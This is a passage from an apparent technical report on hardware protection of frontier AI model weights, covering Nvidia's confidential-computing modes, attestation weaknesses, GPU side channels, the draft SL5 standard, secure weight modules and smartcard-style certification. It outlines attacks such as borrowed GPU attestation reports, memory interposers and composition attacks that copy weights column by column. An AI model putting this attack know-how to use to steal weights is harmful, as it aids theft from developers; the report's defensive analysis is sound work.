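| Blackwell, up to eight GPUs | Encrypted | Encrypted | Plaintext |

In Hopper's Protected PCIe mode, all eight GPUs in a server are assigned to one customer. This keeps other customers off the NVLink connections between the GPUs, but it does not stop a technician with a probe from reading the traffic. Most of that traffic would normally be the model's intermediate results, although some ways of dividing a model among GPUs also send weights.

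The last column is less certain for Blackwell than for Hopper. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) describes the memory of the B300, a Blackwell GPU, as protected by a firewall and not encrypted. This description is based on the earlier analysis of the H100 and the paper's own speed measurements. Matrix multiplication on the B300 was as fast in confidential mode as without it. One would expect this if the memory is unencrypted, but a fast enough encryption circuit might give a similar result. A separate memory test ran about 9% slower in confidential mode.

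A server with eight 80-gigabyte H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, too little for a terabyte of weights. Four B300s, with about 287 gigabytes each, could hold them. Nvidia's confidential-computing modes cover at most eight GPUs in one server, so a developer who spreads a model over several servers also has to encrypt the network between them.

### The cost of encrypted transfers

Because the GPU works on plaintext, confidential mode slows it very little while the data stays on the GPU. The slowdown comes from moving data in and out. Yin and Wang measured a fall in transfer speed from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second on the B300 when a program used the GPU in the usual way. An H200, from the Hopper generation, showed almost the same fall.

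For weights, this matters most when a server loads the model. The standard loader of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, took 287 seconds to load an open model of about 63 gigabytes. A loader designed for confidential mode took 8.4 seconds. At those rates, a terabyte would take about 75 minutes with the standard loader and just over two minutes with the other.

Confidential computing slowed text generation by 13% to 28% in most of the B300 tests. The software makes many small transfers for each piece of text, and each transfer has a fixed delay of roughly a third of a millisecond. The slowdown was only about 1% when requests arrived slowly, and in another test changing one setting recovered 57% of the lost speed. Most of these results come from single runs, and employees of Phala, which develops confidential-computing software, wrote the paper. If the figures are roughly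 right, an operator with thousands of busy GPUs would have a strong financial reason to leave the protection off, or at least to tune the software carefully.

Blackwell GPUs are also designed to work without the bounce buffer. Under two standards called TDISP and IDE, the GPU reads the virtual machine's private memory directly and the hardware encrypts the connection. This is faster and reduces the risk that a programmer forgets to encrypt something. The server's processor and any switch between it and the GPU must also support the standards. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe this method as an available alternative in one passage and a future one in another. In 2026, Yin and Wang were still waiting for mainstream software to include it.

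### What Nvidia promises to withstand

Nvidia's threat model includes "basic physical attacks" and attackers who control the server's operating system, replace firmware with older versions, or record and replay traffic. It excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" and attempts to shut the service down. Gu and colleagues give opening the package and probing the memory inside as examples of out-of-scope attacks. They consider such attacks difficult and likely to destroy the GPU.

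Smartcard laboratories accept that such attacks ruin samples. Damage would be a bigger obstacle to someone stealing weights, because the GPU's memory loses its contents soon after the power fails. The attacker would have to probe a running GPU with the weights loaded. But they could practise on other GPUs first, and an attacker in RAND's OC5 class could easily afford those.

Nvidia also blocks some less obvious routes to the data. In confidential mode, the GPU sends only general information about the card's health to the small computer that technicians use to manage the server remotely. The GPU also disables its debugging port and the performance counters that programmers use to study how code runs. The white paper's discussion of side channels and related topics covers these measures but does not mention power use or electromagnetic emissions, which smartcard laboratories always measure.

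A more immediate problem is what counts as a basic physical attack. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed the goal that interposers on PCIe and DDR memory "cannot leak data or code". Two months later, TEE.fail used an interposer on DDR, the server's main memory. Nvidia cannot achieve this goal alone, because the server's processor encrypts that memory, and Intel and AMD both exclude the attack from their threat models. A customer who read only Nvidia's white paper would expect protection that neither processor maker offers.

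RAND's recommendation for SL4 requires a trusted execution environment with protection against physical attacks, and RAND found GPUs lacking in 2024. Nvidia has since added protection for the connections outside the GPU package, at least on Blackwell, but physical attacks on the package itself are still out of scope.

### The borrowed GPU report

Nvidia's confidential mode works only with a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. That virtual machine handles the weights before the GPU receives them, holds the shared keys, configures the GPU, and can decide whether to accept the GPU's report. An attacker who breaks into it can therefore steal the weights even if the GPU has no flaw.

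Chuang and colleagues could use the signing key they had extracted from an Intel server to sign a false statement that an ordinary virtual machine was protected by TDX, so they did not need to break into a protected one. A careful customer would also ask for proof of a confidential GPU. For this, the researchers presented a genuine Nvidia report from a GPU in a different computer as their own.

The trick worked because Nvidia's GPUs did not bind their reports to a particular virtual machine, as Goodin (2025) explains in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses from Nvidia, AMD*. The processor's statement and the GPU's report each passed verification, and nothing in either one showed that they came from different machines.

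The researchers demonstrated this on two applications built with Phala's dstack software, one for hosting programming notebooks and one for using a language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while running without hardware protection. A key server that accepted the same evidence would have released the key to the model weights, even though nobody had opened a GPU or stolen its identity key.

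An obvious improvement is to check the processor and the GPU together. Intel (2026) offers a service that attests a protected virtual machine and its H100 or B200 GPUs in one procedure. A draft at the IETF, the internet's main standards body, defines a combined attestation result for TDX machines with Nvidia GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Before a key server releases a secret, this result is meant to show that all the components are cryptographically bound together.

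Joint checks should stop an attacker from combining genuine statements from different machines. They help much less if the processor's signing key has leaked, because the attacker can then sign any statement about the virtual machine that the verifier would accept. In the procedure Gu and colleagues describe, the GPU proves its identity to the virtual machine but receives no proof in return, so an attacker could probably connect a real GPU to an unprotected virtual machine. Binding would force the attacker to have a suitable GPU, which a dishonest cloud company already has. A list of approved server processors, or memory encryption that resists interposers, would address the cause more directly.

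The checks also have to be reliable enough that operators leave them on. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists a known issue in which GPU attestation might fail because measurement record 9 does not match. A strict key server would then refuse to send the weights to a genuine GPU. An operator under pressure to restore service might configure the server to ignore that record, losing the protection it was meant to provide.

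### What outsiders could and could not verify

Gu and colleagues examined whether data stays protected as it moves between the virtual machine and the GPU. Their server had AMD processors and eight H100s, but its software allowed only one GPU at a time in confidential mode. They modified the open-source parts of Nvidia's driver to record its activity, and copied the shared memory that a dishonest operator could see.

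The researchers found several leaks, none of which exposed any weights. For example, the channel that carries commands to the GPU System Processor encrypted their contents but left sequence numbers and queue positions unencrypted. An attacker can easily find this information by scanning memory in steps of 4,096 bytes for a page that starts with its own address, because the table that lists the information's location begins that way. By changing the queue positions, the attacker may be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands. The duration of transfers on a related channel also revealed their approximate size.

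The team then tested the firewall by reading all of the roughly 4.2 million positions in the H100's control area. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. Nvidia has not published what each of these registers does, so the team could not tell whether exposing them was safe and asked Nvidia to explain.

The most important unanswered question is whether the weights stay secret and unaltered on their way to the GPU. Applications send their data and programs to the GPU through CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, parts of which are closed-source. Gu and colleagues substituted their own version of an encryption library and saw CUDA use the keys meant for encrypted copies. That is encouraging, but they still rated the secrecy and integrity of this path as unknown.

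Gu and colleagues also could not find out how the Secure Processor starts or receives its firmware. Nvidia's patents and a talk by its engineers disagree about which control processor produces the attestation report. Gu and colleagues point out that the answer makes no difference to users, because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. It would matter to a laboratory deciding where on the chip to look for the signing key's emissions.

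At AVA_VAN.5, the developer would supply the design and the source code, so an evaluator would not have to guess. The IBM and Ohio State team worked carefully and reported its findings to Nvidia, but it could test only what is visible from outside the GPU. Its results are fairly good evidence that the main encrypted channels exist and work as Nvidia describes, but not that the closed parts are free of mistakes.

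### Side channels on GPUs

Before confidential GPUs existed, researchers had reconstructed neural networks by observing traffic on memory and PCIe connections. Encrypting the traffic makes that much harder, but it doesn't stop the chip from emitting an electromagnetic field while it computes with plaintext weights.

The clearest demonstration of such a leak is BarraCUDA, an attack by Horváth and colleagues on Nvidia's Jetson Nano, a small computer for devices such as robots and cameras. They recovered the weights of image-recognition networks from the electromagnetic emissions of the computer's GPU. The method resembles power analysis of a bank card, except that the attacker guesses weights instead of bytes of a key.

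The same attack may not work on an H100. The Jetson Nano's GPU has 128 cores, while an H100 has more than 14,000, and many of them work on different weights at the same time. This makes the emissions from any one calculation much harder to isolate. A frontier language model also has far more weights than the networks in the experiment. No one seems to have published a case of extracting a model's weights from a data-centre GPU through its emissions.

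This absence is only weakly reassuring, because an H100 is expensive, few people have the equipment and skill to measure one, and Nvidia does not claim that it resists sophisticated physical attacks. Researchers have also found leaks through GPUs' shared caches and flaws in the separation between users of one GPU. According to Gu and colleagues, these attacks usually require the attacker to share direct access to the GPU with the victim, so they are most dangerous after someone has broken into the protected virtual machine.

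The GPU's small identity and attestation keys are a more promising target than the model weights. Nobody appears to have published a EUCLEAK-style test of the H100's signatures.

### Certificates for Nvidia products

The H100 has one formal validation, a FIPS certificate for a cryptographic module in the GPU. The certificate is evidence that the module performs approved encryption correctly, but it does not cover the firewall around the GPU's memory or the weights stored there.

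In 2026, Nvidia also obtained a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4+ for virtualization software in DRIVE OS, the operating system for its car computers. The software isolates programs running on the same computer from each other. The certificate does not cover Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, although a buyer who searched a list of certificates for Nvidia's name could easily take it as evidence about them.

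No data-centre GPU appears to have a Common Criteria certificate. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude certifications from the scope of their white paper. Nvidia may well have paid laboratories to attack its GPUs in private, but without a public security target and result, an AI developer cannot know what the laboratories tried or how much effort a successful attack would take.

### Rubin, larger groups of GPUs and bare-metal servers

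The hardware is also changing quickly. Red Hat (2026), which sells software for running programs in confidential-computing mode, described the mode in May as available on Hopper and Blackwell and planned for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation. Nvidia announced in January 2026 that Rubin would extend the protection to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and the connections between them. A model of several terabytes could then stay within one protected system instead of crossing an ordinary network between servers.

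A larger system also requires customers to trust more equipment. On B300 servers, the operator runs a program called Fabric Manager, which configures the switches that connect the GPUs. Yin and Wang note that customers can verify their GPUs and the virtual machine, but not this program or the routes it sets. NVLink encryption should prevent the operator from reading misrouted traffic, provided the operator cannot interfere with how the GPUs agree on their keys.

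Confidential GPUs are now found outside the largest cloud companies. Super Protocol (2026), a company that sells confidential-computing software, supports "bare-metal" servers, which are physical machines rather than virtual ones rented from a cloud. These servers may be in a shared data centre or on a customer's own premises, where the owner of the building may be the person the model's developer wants to keep out. That owner could attack the server's memory, as in the TEE.fail attack, or study the GPU package for as long as needed.

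## Designs for hardware built to hold model weights

Nvidia does not claim that its GPUs can keep weights secret from someone who opens the package and probes the memory inside. Three plans published in 2026, none of them implemented yet, are meant to protect against such attackers: a draft standard for AI companies and their suppliers, a sealed device that would store and run a model, and a purpose-built data centre.

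### A data centre with a narrow exit

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wrote the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (version 0.1, March 2026) with help from security staff at AI companies. The standard assumes an attacker at the top level of RAND's 2024 scale, with about 1,000 experts, years of work and up to $1 billion. The Task Force wants AI companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to reach this level of protection within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 therefore focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

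The draft is mainly for a company whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves. The Task Force expects such a company to earn more from that research than from selling access to its models.

Under the draft, all the company's protected systems are on a network with no outside connection. The machines that use the weights directly form a smaller isolated network, which the Task Force calls a Weight Enclave. The term here refers to a group of machines in one building, not a protected area of a processor. Only tested and signed programs may run there, and hardware limits how fast data can leave.

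The speed limit works only if the model is much larger than the answers that have to leave, as the Task Force acknowledges. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes up roughly 4 kilobytes, so a service that gives a million such answers a day has to let out 4 gigabytes a day. At that rate, an attacker who compressed a one-terabyte model tenfold could extract it in 25 days. A company that uses the model only for its own research can set a much lower limit. The Task Force suggests sending out less data by, for example, removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves.

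### What accelerators would have to do

In addition to securing the building, the Task Force wants accelerators to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the server, taps the connections between chips, or physically attacks the accelerator. The table compares its main requirements with Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs.

| Requirement | Purpose | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in root of trust with its own identity key | Lets the accelerator prove to a distant server what it is and what firmware it runs | Present |
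| Dedicated secure element for keys | Keeps keys out of the server's reach | Identity key in fuses; no public evaluation of its physical resistance |
| Memory isolation controlled by the accelerator | Shuts the server out even if the attacker has full control of it | Depends on an enclave on the server's processor |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Makes tapped connections useless | Present for up to eight GPUs in a server |
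| Signature checks on all code, including the programs that run the model | Stops an attacker from loading a program that copies weights | Depends partly on an enclave on the server's processor |
| Tamper protection for the cores and memory | Protects weights where they are unencrypted | Opening the package is outside Nvidia's threat model |

Blackwell's dependence on the server's processor is a serious weakness, since the TEE.fail attack extracted signing keys from such processors with cheap equipment. The Task Force also notes that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Nvidia is a partial exception because it promises to withstand "basic" physical attacks, but it still excludes the ones that matter most here.

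The tamper requirement is unusually broad because it covers every place where the weights are unencrypted. A certified security block in one part of the chip would not satisfy it. However, the Task Force lets each company choose its protection based on its own risk assessment, and erasing the weights when someone tampers with the chip is optional, so two companies could both claim to comply even if one had much weaker protection.

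Chip makers have to build these features in before the design goes to the factory, so the Task Force tells AI companies to negotiate with them early. It lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

### Stealing weights with permitted operations

Signature checks do not stop an attacker who misuses approved programs. A language model repeatedly multiplies lists of numbers by large tables of weights. If *W* is such a table and the input is the list (1, 0, 0, …, 0), the product is the first column of *W*. An attacker who controls the server could have the accelerator perform this multiplication and copy the result to memory the server can read. For a table with 10,000 columns, 10,000 requests would return every weight in it.

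Multiplying and copying are both ordinary operations, but together they can be used to steal the weights. Permitted commands were combined in a similar way to expose the IBM 4758's keys. The Task Force calls this a composition attack and finds that current accelerators lack a defence against it.

It describes two defences as promising. The accelerator's firmware could accept operations only in an approved order, so that the server could not copy out a result halfway through the model. Or programmers could combine many operations into one larger program, called a fused kernel, so that the server could not request a multiplication on its own. Fused kernels need no help from the chip maker, but they are harder to write, and someone has to verify that they do not leak weights, either individually or in combination.

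The Task Force is unsure whether either defence is practical for training, fine-tuning or research into how models work internally. Such research often requires the intermediate results that these defences keep inside the hardware.

### Ascend-CC and the untrusted processor

The idea of an approved order of operations comes from Ascend-CC, a research design that Dhar and colleagues published in 2024. It is for neural processing units, a type of AI accelerator, and removes the server's main processor from the parts that the owner of the weights has to trust. Combined with the Task Force's other requirements, a design of this kind would work roughly as follows:

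1. The accelerator proves its identity and firmware directly to the owner of the weights, who encrypts the weights for that accelerator.
2. The server's processor passes the encrypted weights along but never has the key.
3. The accelerator blocks the server's access to part of its own memory, and only then decrypts the weights there.
4. The firmware checks that the server requests approved operations in the approved order.
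5. The accelerator encrypts the results before it lets the server read that memory again.

An interposer on the server's main memory threatens weights on their way to an Nvidia GPU, but in this design it would capture only data that the owner had encrypted for the accelerator. An attestation key stolen from the server's processor would also be useless, because the owner never relies on that key. The borrowed-report attack would fail too, since only the GPU that signed the report could decrypt the weights.

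This approach makes protection of the weights depend entirely on the accelerator. A flaw in its firmware could expose the weights directly, and an attacker who extracted its identity key could impersonate it. Leaving out the server's processor also doesn't stop someone from opening the accelerator.

### How a company would prove that it meets the draft

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* builds on NIST SP 800-53, the American government's catalogue of security controls, by adding stricter instructions to some of them. An assessor would therefore mainly check whether the company has carried out each control.

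The most specific check for accelerators requires the company to test a sample before accepting a delivery. It must confirm that the server cannot read protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs, and that the firmware rejects unsigned code. These tests can show that the features work, but they do not include measuring power use or firing a laser. Other controls call for inspections, such as X-rays, to find counterfeit or altered parts, but these would not reveal that a genuine chip leaks its key.

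The draft sets a FIPS level only for the devices that encrypt traffic between buildings. Each connection needs two of these devices in series, from different manufacturers and validated at FIPS 140-3 Level 3 or above. Using two manufacturers is a sensible response to the kind of shared flaw that affected Infineon's chips, but the Task Force does not extend this requirement to accelerators.

The Task Force mentions the Common Criteria standard only in a passage quoted from NIST, which lists it as a reference on security architecture and design. It does not ask for a Common Criteria certificate, AVA_VAN level or attack-potential score. This is surprising for the secure element that every accelerator must contain, because laboratories already certify such blocks against attackers with high attack potential. Without such a requirement, a chip maker could supply almost any isolated key store and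 call it a secure element.

The company's own chief security officer or site manager accredits the building. The Task Force asks whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

### The secure weight module

A more radical option is to replace the general-purpose accelerator. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 specialists which AI security work deserved priority. A tamper-proof "secure weight module" ranked eighth for importance, four places below confidential computing, and was not among the ten most cost-effective priorities. The scores come largely from a workshop with 14 participants, and are decent evidence of what specialists consider urgent but not of whether anyone can build the device.

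The module closely resembles the variant of a hardware security module that RAND proposed in 2024, in a report whose first author, Sella Nevo, is also a senior author of the new agenda. The device would store the weights and do all the model's calculations inside one sealed boundary. Its memory would have a write-once area for the weights and a separate area for questions, intermediate results and answers. Fixed connections would let the circuits use the weights without letting anyone copy them into the second area. A separate monitoring circuit would raise an alarm if the chip performed an operation that wasn't permitted.

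In a trusted execution environment, the weights' safety depends on dozens of components, including drivers, firmware and the software that manages virtual machines. A module built to hold the weights would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions. It would receive questions and return answers through a small interface enforced by hardware. Other functions might be added later, but each would enlarge the interface.

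Such a simple device would be easier to verify formally, which means proving mathematically that its design has a stated property. Gekker and colleagues think such proofs are probably impractical for ordinary processors with billions of transistors. A fast AI accelerator also needs many transistors, but a large share of them form copies of the same multiplication circuit. This repetition should make the proof more manageable.

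Size is a harder problem, because Gekker and colleagues describe both memory areas as on the chip, but a terabyte of weights would require many chips. The boundary would also have to enclose the connections between them. The owner would need to be able to install security updates and new keys without giving attackers another way in.

### What the answers reveal

Even a perfect enclosure would leak some information about the weights, because the model's answers depend on them. An attacker can use distillation, which means training another model on those answers until it behaves similarly. Gekker and colleagues regard this as an unsolved problem for many uses of the module. Such leakage is much easier to prevent in an ordinary HSM, because cryptographers have spent decades designing signatures that reveal practically nothing about the key.

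They suggest that the module return less detail. At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token. With 100,000 possible tokens and two bytes per probability, the full list takes up 200 kilobytes, whereas the chosen token's number fits into 17 bits, or just over two bytes. Returning only the token reduces the output almost 100,000-fold. The module could also add random noise, hide the model's intermediate reasoning, or check for suspicious series of questions. These measures would slow distillation, but an attacker with enough answers could still learn a lot.

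### Evidence for the module

Gekker and colleagues treat FIPS 140-3 as a foundation for tamper resistance, but point out that it was not explicitly designed to resist attacks by states. They want a new specification that also covers intrusion detection, erasure and defences against electromagnetic and power analysis. Their description of the module does not mention the Common Criteria or attack potential, although smartcard laboratories have tested defences against electromagnetic and power analysis for decades.

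Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance against states will take between 18 months and four years to develop. The complete module is probably several years away. It is meant to run models with less than about 10% loss of speed, and the accelerator's design is expected to be a bigger obstacle to this than the security features.

Elsewhere in the agenda, they propose standards for elite red-teaming, in which hired attackers test an AI company's defences. The red team would receive insider passwords, access to buildings and detailed knowledge of the systems so that it could imitate a state's best operations. Evaluators at AVA_VAN.5 receive inside knowledge for a similar reason. Gekker and colleagues say that no commercial service can fully imitate a state attacker. A module that survived the test might therefore still be broken by a real state attack.

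The agenda gives two weeks as an example of a deadline for urgent repairs. That may be realistic for software, but a flaw in the module's fixed circuits could require a new chip. Gekker and several co-authors also work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming to AI companies. They disclose this conflict of interest, and RAND had independent reviewers check the recommendations for bias.

### Sealing hot accelerators in an enclosure

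An HSM encloses fairly simple circuits, as Gekker and colleagues note, whereas a secure weight module would enclose something close to a full GPU.

Heat is the most obvious difficulty. Eight accelerators that draw 700 watts each produce 5,600 watts of heat. Removing it with air that warms by 10 degrees would take about 28,000 litres of air a minute, and the vents would leave large gaps in the mesh. About 8 litres of water a minute would remove the same heat through two narrow pipes. Liquid cooling is therefore more plausible, but the designer still has to guard the openings for the pipes, power cables and data connections.

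An attacker could also use the cooling system, chilling the water before cutting the power so that the memory keeps its contents longer. Temperature sensors would be harder to set than in an HSM, because an accelerator's temperature varies with its workload. The designer would have to allow a wide normal range or accept false alarms that erase the model.

Unlike an HSM, which needs to erase only one short key, an enclosure around unencrypted weights has to wipe the accelerator's whole memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of about 3.3 terabytes a second, so overwriting everything would take roughly 24 milliseconds. That is fast enough in principle, but only if the memory circuits still work and have reserve power, and an attacker would try to disable them first. Encrypting the accelerator's memory would be safer, because the enclosure would then need to erase only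 the key.

Repairs may be the bigger cost. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft NIST publication, describes hardware failures in very dense AI data centres as daily and sometimes hourly events. Suppose one accelerator a day fails in a data centre with 10,000. Technicians would normally replace 365 a year. If the accelerators were in sealed units of eight that nobody could reopen, and the operator replaced the whole unit each time, it would lose 2,920 a year, or 29% of the total.

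The operator could keep using damaged units with seven working accelerators. It could also send them to a trusted workshop that opens, repairs and reseals them, but this would give a spy a good opportunity to insert a hidden device, so the workshop would need the kind of security audit that smartcard factories undergo.

Most of the SL5 Task Force's specific physical requirements apply to the room around the hardware rather than the hardware itself. Two authorised people must always be present, and visiting technicians need a constant escort. Shielded racks must reduce radio emissions by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power. The shielding protects against someone listening from outside the rack, but it doesn't stop someone from using a probe inside it.

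Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if secrets are accessible in the room, or 15 minutes if staff have locked them in approved containers. The shorter limit seems appropriate for running servers, particularly since the TEE.fail attack takes 15 minutes by one estimate. An authorised technician would not set off the alarm, so the draft depends on vetting, escorts and the two-person rule to protect against insiders.

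### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) applies the principle of a small, controlled interface to a whole building. The proposed data centre would run models but not train them. RAND intends it to meet Security Level 5 and to protect users' data and the underlying algorithms as well as the weights.

The design divides the system into isolated parts and connects them with data diodes, which carry data in only one direction. A simple data diode is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. An attacker who takes over the receiving computer cannot send anything back through the fibre, because that end has no transmitter.

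A model that answers questions needs traffic in both directions, so a data centre of this kind needs at least one path in and another out. The path for questions cannot carry weights out, and defenders can therefore concentrate on the path for answers. A compromised accelerator could still hide pieces of the weights in answers that look normal, so a limit on total output would also be necessary.

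RAND recommends that engineers give each component only the features it needs, formally verify the protocols that components use to communicate, and apply formal methods to the most important components, from the first concept down to the circuits. A formal proof covers every possible input, including those that no one tested, so it could rule out memory errors like the ones Ledger found in an HSM.

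A proof still covers only the properties specified in it. The mathematical model usually contains only ones and zeros, so a circuit that provably follows its rules may leak a key through its power use. Formal proof is therefore useful alongside physical testing but is a poor replacement for it.

RAND accepts considerable restrictions in return for security in its proposed data centre, which would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. An AI company that updates its models and software every few weeks would find it very hard to work under these restrictions.

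According to RAND, such data centres could be built today with proven technologies. This seems to conflict with the SL5 Task Force's doubts about accelerators and with the years of development that the secure weight module needs. The most likely explanation is that RAND's design relies on separation and a guarded building, so it does not need accelerators that can withstand being opened. If so, the design offers little to a company that has to install its model on a customer's premises. RAND's next step is detailed design and prototyping, so nobody has yet shown that the complete system works.

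### NIST's draft on AI data centres

NIST's draft deals with more ordinary AI data centres. Guo and Tomlinson divide these centres into four zones, for computing, storage, outside access and management, and compare the centres with the supercomputers that scientists use. They name model theft as a major threat. Their reference design has a gateway that receives requests from outside users, whereas the SL5 Task Force forbids any outside connection. Guo and Tomlinson mention limits on how fast data can enter and leave only as an option for some high-security sites.

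NIST's draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, power and cooling systems, suppliers and staff to other work. The SL5 Task Force places many of its strictest requirements in those areas, so a company could follow the draft closely and still have little protection against a bribed technician.

Both drafts draw on NIST's security controls. Guo and Tomlinson intend to build on a set that NIST has already adapted for supercomputers. Their draft analyzes threats and gives basic recommendations as groundwork for later guidelines, but it does not set out a scheme for certifying hardware. The public could comment on it until 25 September 2026.

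NIST's guidelines are voluntary for companies, and they do not apply to American national security systems unless the responsible officials approve. National security is one of the main uses RAND recommends for its secure data centre, so those officials would have to decide what evidence to demand from its builders.

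## What smartcard evaluation could and could not do for weight-protection hardware

Officials and AI companies could start from smartcard evaluation, which banks and passport offices already rely on, when deciding what evidence to demand for weight-protection hardware. But most of that hardware is larger than a smartcard chip and has had much less independent testing.

| Hardware | Asset | Trusted part | Attacker's physical access | Attacks tested | Who tests | Public breaks |
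|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smartcard chip | Short keys | One small chip and its firmware | Unlimited | Probing, faults, side channels, software | Licensed laboratory with the design and source code | ROCA, Titan, EUCLEAK |
| Certified block in a larger chip (PP-0117) | Short keys | One block and its firmware | Unlimited | The same, plus attacks through the host chip | Licensed laboratory with the design and source code | None widely reported |
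| HSM | Short keys | A card or box with its own software | Restricted by the operator, though some enclosures resist drilling | A fixed list (FIPS 140-3) or the laboratory's own attacks (EN 419221-5) | Accredited laboratory | IBM 4758, Ledger's attack |
| Server enclave | Keys, programs and data in memory | Processor, firmware and the enclave's program | Physical attacks mostly excluded | No public list | Manufacturer and outside researchers | Battering RAM, WireTap, TEE.fail |
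| Nvidia GPU in confidential mode | Unencrypted weights | GPU, firmware, driver and a server enclave | "Basic" attacks only | No public list | Nvidia and outside researchers | Borrowed GPU report |
| Secure weight module (proposed) | Unencrypted weights | A sealed accelerator with no operating system | Unlimited, by a state | None yet | Undecided | Not built |

The last column is a poor guide to relative strength, because many researchers can afford to buy and dismantle a login token, but very few can afford to ruin data-centre GPUs.

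### Laboratories, attack lists and scores

The smartcard practice of giving independent laboratories access to the design should transfer well. Gu and colleagues could not tell what 1,042 readable registers in an H100 do without Nvidia's internal documents, but an evaluator who had them could look the registers up. The obstacle is commercial, because Nvidia would have to show its designs to a laboratory, as smartcard makers have done for decades.

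The laboratories would also need better tools. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) notes that chips made with processes below 7 nanometres have features too small for most common circuit-editing tools. The small features also make invasive attacks harder for thieves. If an attack needs a machine that costs more than €200,000 in both phases, the equipment alone accounts for 11 of the 31 points required for AVA_VAN.5. But an attacker who measures emissions or taps a connection outside the chip does not need to edit circuits.

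The practice of keeping a shared attack list could also transfer, because European certification bodies have made one for products other than smartcards. According to SOG-IS's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), a separate group called JEDS contributes to the rules for HSMs, tachographs and smart meters. The HSM annex covers analysis of sound and electromagnetic emissions. A list for accelerators would include memory interposers, borrowed attestation reports, and sequences of permitted operations that together copy out the weights.

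Accelerator makers, cloud companies and AI developers would have to share attacks with one another, as the members of JHAS do. These attacks would be harder to keep secret than attacks on bank cards, because spies would target a confidential list of ways to steal frontier models.

Evaluators have already used explicit scoring outside smartcards. PSA Certified (2020), a scheme for connected devices, lists the smartcard scoring rules among its references. The newer edition (PSA Certified, 2025) has its own table, which scores the familiar five factors of time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment. A similar table for accelerators would make security arguments more concrete. For example, TEE.fail's illustrative score of 18 to 24 shows how far server enclaves are from the smartcard standard.

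However, the existing points would not suit AI accelerators. ENISA says that evaluators need to consider the cost of samples, but the table assigns points only for the number of samples an attack requires. At an assumed $30,000 each, nine accelerators would cost $270,000, more than many bespoke machines, and still add no points.

Exploitation is a bigger problem, because evaluators could reasonably treat the weights like a shared master key and give exploitation no points. Without open samples, an attack can score at most 32 points for identification: 6 for time, 7 for expertise, 9 for knowledge, 3 for samples and 7 for equipment. Almost every product that has any successful attack would then fail at the threshold of 31. An accelerator group would have to choose a new threshold, and its members would include the companies whose products have to pass.

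### A layered evaluation

For large systems, composite certificates are the most useful part of the precedent, because they let different laboratories examine different layers. An evaluation for weight protection might have three layers.

| Layer | What evaluators examine | Result required | Conditions handed to the next layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | Probing, faults, side channels and attacks through the host chip | AVA_VAN.5 | For example, the block must measure the first firmware itself |
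| Accelerator | Taps on its connections, emissions, faults, debug ports, memory access rules and combinations of permitted operations | A stated attack score and a measured limit on how fast weights can leak | For example, the longest time an intruder may spend at the rack |
| Facility | Guards, escorts, alarms, shielding, network limits and staff vetting | Evidence for every protection that the accelerator's evaluators assumed | A list of approved machines for the key server |

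The bottom layer could use Eurosmart's existing profile for security blocks. Eurosmart (2021) names the 16 members that wrote the first draft, including Qualcomm, Samsung and Xilinx, which AMD later bought. Nvidia, Google and Amazon were not among them, but they can still use the profile.

The conditions in the last column serve the same purpose as the security guidance that Infineon supplies with its chips. Suppose the accelerator's evaluators assume that no intruder spends more than five minutes at a rack. The facility's assessors would then have to time how long guards take to reach a rack, and ask about technicians, who may work on one for two hours without setting off an alarm. If technicians can bring tools, the assumption is false and the accelerator needs to resist a longer attack.

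Gaps between layers are a familiar problem in product certification. In a webinar on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC (2025) warned manufacturers to "mind the gap" between the Act, which covers a full product throughout its life, and a certificate that may cover only part of it. In an AI server, a certificate could leave out the main processor, the program that loads the weights, or the key server. Each of these needs its own evaluation unless, as in the Ascend-CC design, it never handles unencrypted weights or their key.

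Layers add protection only if the attacker has to get through all of them. A thief who must pass the guards and then open the accelerator faces both obstacles. But often each layer has its own route to the weights, and then the easiest route determines the security of the whole system:

- If the root of trust is strong and the accelerator is weak, the thief leaves the keys alone and reads the unencrypted weights from the accelerator's memory.
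- If the accelerator is strong and the root of trust is weak, the thief extracts an identity key, builds a fake accelerator and asks the key server for the weight key.
- If both are strong and the facility is weak, a bribed administrator may copy the weights from somewhere else.

Developers save checkpoints during training so that they can recover from a failure. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that these checkpoints are portable copies of the model. If one is stored unencrypted on an ordinary storage server, the certified hardware does not protect the weights.

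A company that uses several kinds of accelerator has a similar problem, because a thief can target the less protected chips unless the company keeps its most sensitive models off them. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (elsiejang1, early 2026) found public evidence of built-in confidential computing only in Nvidia's accelerators. Anthropic also uses chips from Google and Amazon.

Petrie's proposed off-switch puts thousands of small security blocks in an accelerator, each of which stops part of the calculation unless it receives a licence. An attacker who wants to use a stolen accelerator has to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the chip. This kind of redundancy doesn't help keep weights secret, because a thief needs only one place where they leak.

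### More logic, faster changes and fewer suppliers

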